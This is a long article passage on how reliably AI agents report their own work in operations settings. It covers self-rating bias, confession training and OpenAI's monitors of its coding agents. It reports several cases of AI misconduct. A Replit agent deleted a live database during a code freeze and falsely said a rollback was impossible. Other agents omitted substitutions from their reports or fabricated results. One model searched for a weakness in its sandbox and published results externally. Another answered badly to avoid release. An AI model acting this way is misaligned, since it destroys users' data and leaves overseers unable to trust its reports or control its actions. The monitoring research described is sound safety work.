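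The scores do not give the error rate of Anthropic's agent or any other agent in service, because the researchers chose tasks that would be difficult for leading models, 13 of the 20 tasks use the same chat application, and no engineer was there to steer the agent. They also cite Cloud-OpsBench, a benchmark that tests only diagnosis. Models in it named the right cause 76 per cent of the time but, by the benchmark's measure, properly grounded it in evidence only 38 per cent of the time. An operator may therefore read a correct diagnosis and be unable to tell from the report why it is correct.

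### The arithmetic of silence

Most of the time, the operator receives no report and assumes all is well. Anthropic's customer guide *Watch monitors and alerts* includes a routine in which Claude checks a dashboard every two hours and posts only if something has changed. A team can also list known false alarms for Claude to skip. This saves a lot of reading, but silence is less reassuring if a fault could also have stopped the report.

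Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, makes the difference clear. The following numbers are only illustrative, since real rates vary from system to system. Suppose that 1 per cent of changes are faulty, that the agent reports 80 per cent of faults, and that it raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound changes. The chance that a change is faulty when the agent has reported nothing is then:

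(0.01 × 0.20) ÷ (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

The top of the fraction is the chance that a change is faulty and the agent misses it. The bottom adds the chance that the change is sound and the agent correctly stays silent. Now suppose that whatever causes the fault also stops the agent from reporting it. The agent is then silent about every fault, so 0.20 becomes 1:

(0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1 per cent.

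The same calculation is easier to follow in whole numbers. Of 10,000 changes, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound.

| Does the fault also stop the report? | Faulty changes with no report | Sound changes with no report | Chance of a fault when there is no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 9,405 | 0.21% |
| Half the time | 60 | 9,405 | 0.63% |
| Always | 100 | 9,405 | 1.05% |

If reporting works independently of the fault, the absence of a report cuts the risk to about a fifth of the original 1 per cent. If every fault stops the report, the absence of a report raises the risk slightly above 1 per cent, because the only reports left are false alarms about sound changes.

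The operator would have trouble telling these situations apart. The agent would report on 575 of the 10,000 changes in the first case and 495 in the last, a difference that is easy to miss from week to week. Yet a team with 1,000 unreported changes should expect about two hidden faults in the first case and ten or eleven in the last.

A single cause can both create a fault and keep the agent from reporting it. A network failure could break the service and cut the agent off from its measurements. An agent that misreads a graph and releases a bad change may misread the same graph when deciding whether to report a problem. A heartbeat, meaning a signal sent at fixed intervals whose absence raises an alarm, would reveal that an agent had stopped but not that a working agent was mistaken. The same limit applies to another routine in Anthropic's guide, in which Claude posts one line for every service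 each morning, even if all is well. People can notice a missing post, but they can't tell a wrong "green" from a correct one by reading it.

### Replit and the impossible rollback

A false report can do more harm than silence if the operator acts on it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and despite instructions to wait for human approval.

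Lemkin then tried to find out whether he could recover the data. In posts from 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had reported that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He later found that the rollback worked. The agent may have made up its answer, or it may have lacked information about what the platform could do.

He could also have consulted Replit's documentation. The passage quoted by The Stack described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that would also reverse database changes. It referred to the "development environment", so a customer might have wondered whether it covered live data, but it was still a reason to try the rollback before accepting that the data had gone. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent's false claim delayed the recovery, and the agent had also reportedly produced fabricated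 test results and fake data.

Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said that the company had backups. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quoted Masad on the backups but still repeated the claim that there was no way to roll back. Palcuie warns that the same can happen with unreviewed postmortems, where an agent's false statement can enter the written account and remain there after it has been corrected.

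The false claim made the agent's mistake look worse than it was, so an operator who expects an agent to play down its failures would have had no particular reason to doubt it. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. Replit separated customers' test and live databases, improved its rollback and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases and better rollbacks help even if the agent's next report is just as unreliable.

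### Repairing Claude without Claude

Lemkin could turn to documentation and a restore function that worked without the agent. Palcuie's position is more awkward because the service he repairs is also his main tool for repairing it. Since January 2026, he has often asked Claude about an incident before opening his own dashboards. If Claude is completely down, he has to go back to the dashboards and logs, which is slower, but at least he knows his tool has failed.

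A partial fault is harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but the company found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's admission that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If engineers use Claude to investigate such a fault, the same fault may affect its work, but its report would still arrive on time and might read as well as usual.

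Designers of industrial control systems knew about this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on factories, power stations and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observes that an automatic controller can hide a failure by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. She concludes that "automatic systems should fail obviously". By that reasoning, Claude's engineers can handle a complete outage more easily than a slight loss of accuracy, although the outage is worse for customers at the time.

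### Losing the skill to check

An engineer who works without Claude, or who doubts its answer, needs to know how to diagnose the system unaided. Bainbridge argues that automation removes the practice this knowledge requires. Designers automate the work they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But people forget what they do not use, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. By the time they have to take over, something has already gone wrong, and handling it takes more skill than ordinary operation does.

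Operators also need to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An on-call engineer woken at night has no such period and relies on the agent's situation report instead. Watching the system does not keep people prepared either, because studies of attention found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms can take over the watching, but Bainbridge asks who would notice if the alarms stopped working.

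A company may not notice the loss of skill for years. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Palcuie has a similar worry about on-call work, which he calls the learning problem. He asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, and the engineer approves it and it works. Senior engineers are good at handling incidents because they have been through many. Junior engineers usually begin with the easy ones, which an agent will take over first, so they may be unprepared for a serious incident that the agent cannot solve.

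Engineers may also lose motivation. Palcuie explains that companies give on-call duty to a small team partly because people who have been woken by a fault will make sure to fix its cause. An engineer who sleeps through the alarm has less reason to. Palcuie says he has not settled the question, and one of his own experiences points the other way. A colleague with two or three months on the team and no on-call training used Claude to find the source of a crash before Palcuie had read two pages of logs. This shows that a novice with the tool can find evidence quickly, but not that the novice would have caught the false capacity diagnosis.

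A recent experiment supports part of this worry. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant and then tested them. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers (InfoQ, 2026). Those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those without it scored 67 per cent. Anthropic, which ran the trial, reports that the gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill closest to on-call diagnosis. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

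How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. InfoQ reports that participants who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose their own approach, so the better engineers may simply have been more likely to ask about concepts. The trial also measured how people learn something new over a short period, so it is more relevant to Palcuie's junior colleagues than to the slow decline in experienced operators' skills that concerned Bainbridge.

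*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when the penalty for asking was smaller, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available, though weaker solvers may have asked more to begin with. The researchers suggest that people might keep more of their skill if they had to attempt a problem before getting help. An on-call team could try this on minor incidents by having the engineer write down a likely cause before opening the agent's report.

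Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, training them on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also concluded that the most successful automation, which people rarely need to correct, may require the greatest investment in training. A company that adopted an agent to save its engineers' time may therefore have to spend some of that time training them.

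### Why faster reports can still help

Engineers working without an agent also start without a reliable report. Before Malhotra had his agent, it would have taken an hour's work to explain the message about the missing tests. People also jump to conclusions. Palcuie says that engineers see two lines move together on a graph and blame the latest release, much as Claude blames a shortage of capacity. Malhotra's favourite entry in lessons.md is one Claude wrote about him after he assumed a cause from a settings file without checking the measurements.

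The volume of work strengthens the case for AI reports. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that human review cannot keep pace with machine-written code. If so, without an agent's report, an investigation will often start much later or not happen. A diagnosis that is sometimes wrong can still improve oversight if it reaches someone with the time and knowledge to test it.

Palcuie's working methods suggest how to make that testing easier. When an alarm goes off, he gives Claude the exact query behind the alarm and asks it to explore from there, so the investigation starts from a measurement that Claude did not choose. He treats its "root cause" as one of several possibilities. If Claude suggests undoing a recent release and that is easy to do, he undoes it and checks whether the errors fall. If the guess was wrong, he loses a few minutes and can see the mistake on the error graph, whatever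 Claude reports.

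## How well models judge their own actions

After a rollback, Palcuie checks the error graph himself, whatever Claude reports. He could skip this if a model's account of its own work were reliable, but the account can fail in four ways. Suppose the web shop's agent rolls back the wrong program and reports that the checkout is fixed. It may not have detected that payments are still slow. It may have detected this but rated the repair too highly because the repair was its own. It may explain its choice wrongly, citing the logs when an engineer's suggestion actually influenced it. Or its log may contain a failed test that it left out of the report. The operator reads the same report in each case, but the remedies differ. A new measurement can expose a fault that the agent missed, while an omission may be found only if somebody reads the log.

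### Faults that models do not notice

Agents are best at noticing faults that produce an error message. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that carried out tasks in business management software by writing code. When the code contained a wrong field name, the software returned an error that the agent could act on. But the software accepted code that broke a company policy or made a poor choice, and the agent then almost always reported success. In one case the agent invented a rule for storing damaged LED boards in the fridge, then wrote working code that followed it. The paper suggests that training encourages this, because coding models learn from scripts that run and tests that pass. Rolling back the wrong program is the same kind of fault, because the command succeeds without an error.

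Sometimes a model misses an error that it has the knowledge to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed this by placing the same mistake in two positions. In a conversation with a language model, the software labels each message as the user's or the model's. Tsui put an error such as "1 + 1 = 3" either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. He defined the blind spot as

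1 − (share of right final answers when the error is the model's ÷ share when the error is the user's).

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors when they appear in the user's messages, but only 28 when the same errors appear in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 openly available models was 64.5 per cent.

Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In commonly used training datasets, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" to signal a change of course. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent without retraining, so the models could evidently already correct the mistake.

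The headline figure probably overstates the problem for current agents. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, learn from examples full of corrections, and Tsui found their blind spot small or even negative. The figure also comes from mistakes that Tsui planted himself. When he took errors that models had made on their own, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, even when the errors were presented as someone else's. He treats this as a lower limit on the errors they had the knowledge to catch.

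### The same action, rated twice

A product may also have a model grade its own finished work, as when a coding agent reviews its own change before a company accepts it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears in the conversation. In the baseline, they put the action in the user's message in a new conversation, with a request to rate it. In the "previous turn" version, the same action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and the rating in one reply. A model has self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably in either of the last two versions than in the baseline.

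The main tasks came from programming and computer use. Models wrote patches for real software bugs, and existing tests showed which patches worked. In a security version, the researchers added code comments disguised as instructions from the maintainers to do something unsafe. They kept the cases where the model obeyed, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch. Another set contained 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails. Another test simulated a company in which an AI assistant, under threat of replacement, could email confidential documents to outsiders. Simpler tests used ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

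The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B; and OpenAI's GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two sizes of gpt-oss. The paper counts ten models, but this list has eleven. Developers have since released newer versions of most of them.

Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a model's ratings separated working patches from broken ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

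| Where the patch appears | AUROC for the model's own patches | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, in the user's message | 0.99 | 1 |
| The model's previous reply | 0.92 | 8 |
| The same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 11 |

The ratings separated working patches from broken ones less well because they rose more for the broken ones. They therefore became less accurate on the patches an operator most needs to catch. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 gave these ratings, so they are best read as one model's results on one task.

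In one of the security settings, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction, with the model rating its own action as riskier, were five to ten times less common.

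Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of its code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result for reasoning models, but the tasks differ. Tsui's models had to recover from a mistake planted partway through a short problem, which a model can learn to do from examples, while Sonnet 4 had to grade finished code that it had already reasoned its way to.

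The researchers tested the bias only in short, simple conversations, not over the many steps of a real investigation, and they do not know what causes it. Telling the model that it had written the patch typically made a difference of no more than half a point out of ten. The large shifts came when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own reply, and they were usually largest when the model had actually written it.

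### Why fixed examples flatter a self-monitor

That last detail affects how a company should test such a system. The usual way to test a monitor is to collect good and bad actions with known answers, often from people or other models, and measure how well the monitor sorts them. Khullar and colleagues ran this kind of test on patches that the rating model had not written. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when those patches appeared as the model's own replies. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that asking the agent to review its work in the same conversation was harmless. But in live use the agent would be reviewing patches it had written itself, for which the table shows lower scores.

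The developer may also set the wrong threshold. Suppose that in the fixed test, broken patches mostly get ratings around 3 out of 10 and working ones around 8, so the shop decides to accept anything above 6. If the agent rates its own broken patches at 7, the shop will release them, although the test results promised that it would catch nearly all of them. (The ratings in this example are invented.)

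When Khullar and colleagues had the models rate their own and each other's code, the inflated ratings were mostly those a model gave its own code. In the computer-use scenarios, however, ratings shifted even though the models had not chosen the actions themselves. A fixed test can therefore reveal some of the bias, but a good result does not show that a self-monitor is free of it.

### Preference for one's own work, and newer models

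Older studies tested whether models prefer their own answers when choosing between several. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. Early studies of this kind often could not separate bias from good judgement, because a strong model's answers may be the best ones.

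Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found another innocent explanation for why models appear to favour their own answers. A model that cannot solve a problem often cannot judge answers to it either, and may pick its own wrong answer by chance. To test for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge still chose the wrong one. On one set of open-ended requests, a small Qwen model favoured its own inferior answers 48.7 per cent of the time, but it favoured other models' inferior answers just as often. Google's Gemma 2 9B favoured its own 43.5 per cent of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after this comparison. When they repeated four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6 per cent of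 the measured preference to uncertainty, but its abstract uses the same number for a different quantity, so the exact share is unclear.

The closest test on newer models, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), supports this correction but adds a complication. It used ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so no judge could recognise its own style of writing. When the judges were not told who had made a selection, their preference for their own disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model",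 sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The judges' own selections averaged 4.92 out of 7 when labelled correctly and 4.50 when labelled as another model's.

Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote a patch hardly mattered. The gap of 0.42 on a seven-point scale for story ingredients may not conflict much with that finding, since it is close to the half point out of ten that they considered minor. Judging story ingredients is also a matter of taste, so a label has more room to influence the score. The label had a smaller effect in Anthropic's own tests. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the company's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed the rating by less than 0.2 points out of ten. The older Claude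 Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism.

These newer results concern labels and style. They do not repeat the comparison in which Khullar and colleagues found the largest effect, where the model's own action appears in the conversation as its earlier reply. A company that wants an agent to review itself this way would have to test how well the current model judges its own actions.

### Wrong explanations afterwards

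An agent can judge its work correctly and still give a false reason for it. Suppose the engineer on duty writes, "I think it was the two o'clock release," and the agent investigates and agrees. Its agreement is an independent second opinion only if it would have blamed the release without the engineer's remark.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell users if a suggestion influenced an answer. They gave each model factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and had it end each response with a line stating what it had relied on. They then asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in the four attempts without it.

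Zhou and colleagues tested whether eleven leading models acknowledged suggestions that had influenced them. Nine did so in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, acknowledged influence more often but also credited suggestions that had made no difference. The researchers scored the models on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success at naming real influences and its success at leaving out irrelevant ones. Guessing scores 0.50 on this measure, and no model scored above 0.66.

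A model may explain itself truthfully in its reasoning without telling the person who needs to know. Researchers trained one model to mention influential suggestions in its reasoning. It did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the accuracy of its final statement to the user stayed at 0.50. Training the final statement directly worked better, raising a small open model's score from 0.49 to 0.86, though the model still made an error in about one of every six responses. The questions were trivia and school-style problems. Outages are much more complex and involve many more possible influences on an agent, so its explanations of its choices there are unlikely to be more accurate.

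### Reports that contradict the log

Deliberate misreporting is the hardest failure to establish because nobody can observe an intention. Researchers instead look for cases where the agent's report contradicts or omits information that was already in its log.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) presents ten such cases. In some, the log contained a message such as "No results found!", and the agent then gave a definite answer that no valid source supported. In others, the agent could not use the requested document, so it took numbers from a different file and presented them as coming from the requested one. Agents also wrote a synthetic report and then analysed it as if it were evidence. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs do not show how often agents behave this way.

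Newer agents make similar omissions. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested agents under pressure. In one test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed to attach a file, so it wrote and attached replacement content and did not mention the substitution in its final report. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a supposed compliance notice to exclude certain songs from a playlist, although the user had asked for every recommendation. Claude left the songs out and reported the task as complete without mentioning them. The task categories varied in size, so the number of deceptive cases in each does not show which kind of pressure is most dangerous.

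Each of these reports would mislead an operator whether or not the agent meant it to. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an arithmetic puzzle with checkable answers. Small models falsely claimed success in 9 to 28 per cent of their failures, and a somewhat larger model did so in 2 to 59 per cent. The researchers could not tell whether a model that stayed silent had missed its error or noticed it without admitting it.

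The paper's main finding is that results varied widely between training runs. Feng and colleagues trained the same small model 20 times with the same method, which rewarded only correct answers. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34 to 49 per cent, while the share of failures that the model reported ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic were enough to change the outcome of training. The results may not carry over to large commercial models, although eight runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, more than 20 times the size, also varied widely. If they do, a new version of an operations agent could solve as many incidents as the old one but report far fewer of its failures, and a team would notice only if it measured failure reporting separately.

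### The case for asking the agent

Despite these faults, the agent has information that nobody else has. It can report which of its commands was a guess, which check it skipped and where two instructions conflicted. An outside reviewer has to reconstruct this from the log, which may not contain all of it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger argument in an OpenAI post, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. They argue that a model reporting on what it has just done has access to the internal calculations behind its actions, including any that never appeared in its written reasoning, while a second model that reads only the transcript does not.

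Whether models use this access well is an open question. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own work than on another model's. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model often says it cannot introspect reliably. That statement is itself a self-report, so it proves little, but it gives no reason for confidence.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report honestly on their own answers. After answering, the model receives a request for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult choices. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the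 original answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn a second one by admitting that it cheated.

Barak and colleagues explain why training a model to confess should favour the truth. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the program that grades it. Training on the task will reward cheating. In the confession, the model could try to fool the grader again, with the same 50 per cent chance of success. But it could also point to the line where it cheated, which is easy to write and verify, so honesty earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts true admissions more than half the time.

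OpenAI tested confessions on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. When a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences without counting properly, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. In a related experiment, the program that graded both the answers and the confessions was bad at counting. The model learned to fool it in the answers, but its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

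Across OpenAI's tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. This figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed 22 per cent of its misbehaviour. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

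The follow-up by Barak and colleagues used a newer version of the training. After bad behaviour, the trained model was more likely than the untrained one to list it as a failure, where the untrained one might only have said that it was unsure. Results varied between tests and appeared to get worse in one, where a model could deliberately answer badly because a high score would prevent its release. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to keep its score down. Barak and colleagues considered these cases borderline, but an investigator would want to know why the model had answered wrongly.

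OpenAI says that almost all the failed confessions came from genuine confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but it is the most important limitation for on-call work. When Claude mistook a loss of stored results for a rise in demand, it was confused in just this way, and an honest confession would not have included the error. Barak and colleagues' argument is also weaker here, because a grader can easily verify an admission of cheating but has to examine all the work to verify a report that nothing went wrong.

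Confession training may still solve the problem that Feng and colleagues found. In one of their control experiments, a model used a harmless phrase between 0 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run. When training tied the phrase to an explicit rule, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Rewarding honest reports directly might likewise make them more consistent between versions of a model, although nobody in these studies tested that.

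### What a confession proves

After an incident, an operator may ask the agent what went wrong, as Crane did at PocketOS. The reply can be useful, particularly if it names a command or file the operator can look up. But much of it may restate the log. A model that can read the conversation and its instructions can list the rules it broke without special knowledge of why it broke them.

A model's account of its actions also depends on what it is asked. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out what they did not know to ask. If an operator asks "Which rules did you break?", the agent may list rules without mentioning that a measurement was out of date, which could be the more important cause of the problem.

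Zhou and colleagues' figures help to show how little an admission can be worth. Suppose an operator considers it equally likely that an engineer's remark did or did not influence the agent. GPT-5 mini acknowledged influence in 71 per cent of the cases where a suggestion had changed its answer, and in 65 per cent of those where it had not. If it admits to being influenced, the probability that it was influenced rises from 50 per cent to only

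71 ÷ (71 + 65) ≈ 52 per cent.

For GPT-5.5, rates of 55 and 23 per cent give a result of 71 per cent. These rates come from trivia questions, so they would not apply directly to an outage. They do show that the value of an admission depends on how much more often a model admits something when it is true than when it is false, so a model that readily admits to everything provides almost no information.

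Their method is also a better way to find the cause of an incident. A team can restore a test copy of the system to its state beforehand and run the agent many times, with and without the suspected influence. If the agent picks the wrong release in 18 of 20 runs with the engineer's remark and in two of 20 without it, the remark almost certainly mattered, whatever explanation the agent gives. Investigators cannot do this with a person, who remembers the first attempt. The method takes time, however, and works only if the team has kept the agent's instructions, its inputs and the exact version of the model.

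### Asking again in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and the record of the work into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. This removes the bias that comes from the action's position in the original conversation, but it takes a little more computation than a follow-up question because the model has to process the whole record again. Readers might infer from the near-perfect AUROC of 0.99 in their baseline that little else is wrong.

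Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested fresh reviewers on harder work and got much worse results. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model then examined the finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. It could read the code but not run any tests.

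| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate by a fresh reviewer | Average AUROC of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Although the reviewers had not written the patches in the same conversation, they greatly overestimated how many would work and could barely tell good patches from bad. Favouritism does not explain this, because reviewers were overconfident in every pairing of reviewing model and patch-writing model. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches more highly than other models' patches, but Gemini 3 Pro also preferred those of GPT-5.2-Codex. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes reviewers more confident. For one patch that failed, an agent that saw only the task estimated a 45 per cent chance of success and correctly identified the main risk,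 while a reviewer that saw the finished patch estimated 82 per cent.

When reviewers were told to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed patches that they confidently predicted would succeed fell from 72 to 45 per cent. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85 per cent chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs correctly noticed that another part of the program would discard the new data, and gave the fix a 25 per cent chance. The instruction roughly doubled the cost of a review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so the model became no better at finding the bad ones.

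An operator who has only one model should therefore ask it to review the work in a new conversation, and ask what is wrong with the work before asking whether it is right. If the reviewer points to a specific fault, a person can check it. The reviewer's approval is much weaker evidence, because it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the agent that did the work. Claude's repeated misreading of Palcuie's graphs is an everyday example.

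## What a second AI model adds as a monitor

Besides asking for a review in a new conversation, a developer can run a monitor, a second model used only to read what agents do and flag anything that looks wrong. OpenAI runs one on the coding agents its staff use. The company chose its newest model as the monitor, which started a dispute about whether a model can usefully monitor agents so similar to itself.

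### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning agents acting against the intentions of their users or the company. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting. After a session, it read everything the agent had seen, every command the agent had sent, and the agent's chain of thought, or written reasoning. More severe cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

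The monitor found agents that worked around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, or wrote text that could pass for a user's instructions. OpenAI had seen no real case of sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing another goal) or sandbagging (deliberately doing a task badly). It attributed the bad behaviour mainly to overeagerness. Agents kept pursuing the user's goal when they should have accepted a restriction, especially if the request happened to encourage persistence.

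Finding a fault does not always reveal its cause. In one session, an automated program repeatedly asked an agent for the time. After hundreds of these messages, the agent began writing what looked like orders from an angry user, including one to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this was extreme confusion, while some readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

A monitor that reads a session afterwards cannot prevent harm done during it. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, so a warning half an hour later could only have started the recovery sooner. The unmonitored 0.1 per cent came mainly from custom-built or local setups, which OpenAI said it was working to cover. An engineer who improvises a connection to a failing system at night might well be using one.

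OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as cases they had not reported. That is an easy test, because employees only report what they happen to notice. The monitor detected no sabotage, but this is also weak evidence, since a monitor that could not recognise sabotage would also have found none. One of the researchers said that testing the monitor against deliberate attempts to defeat it was now a high priority.

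### Watching a whole task

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a harder case, in which a model works on one problem for hours or days. In an internal test, staff gave the model a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only in the company's chat. The contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public website for code, and the model followed those instead. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, found one, and published its result.

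Most safety checks examine one action at a time, so they can miss a problem in a long task when each step looks acceptable but the steps together do something nobody would approve. In the web shop, an agent might reduce the number of backups to save money, move the order database to a new disk, and delete the old disk to tidy up. An engineer might approve each step separately without noticing that the shop no longer had a spare copy of its orders.

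OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the session record while the agent works. If the agent appears to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. The company also turned the incidents into tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not always misbehave the same way the second time. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. On a production system, the same command could have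 caused an outage, so an operator might reasonably rate it more serious than OpenAI did.

OpenAI designed the first version of the monitor to interrupt people often and has since tuned it to interrupt less. The alarm goes to the user who is waiting for the task to finish, and that user may come to ignore it, as happens with approval prompts. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access, but that report covers only internal use of one model. In the same month, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

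### Should the newest model watch itself?

After the March announcement, a reader told one of OpenAI's researchers that the company monitors its agents because it does not fully trust them, yet it had asked its latest AI to monitor itself. If that model ever began to scheme, the reader objected, it could simply not report itself.

The researcher agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it. He still thought it made sense, for now, to rely mainly on the most powerful models. The main fault OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it, and a model with that fault has no evident reason to protect another agent. He added that several monitors, including older models, read every session.

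His argument is reasonable for the faults OpenAI knows about, but most of that knowledge comes from the monitors. If the newest model could not detect some kind of fault, that kind would be rare in OpenAI's findings however common it was in practice. The older monitors and the employees' reports give some protection, but only against faults that those monitors or employees can recognise.

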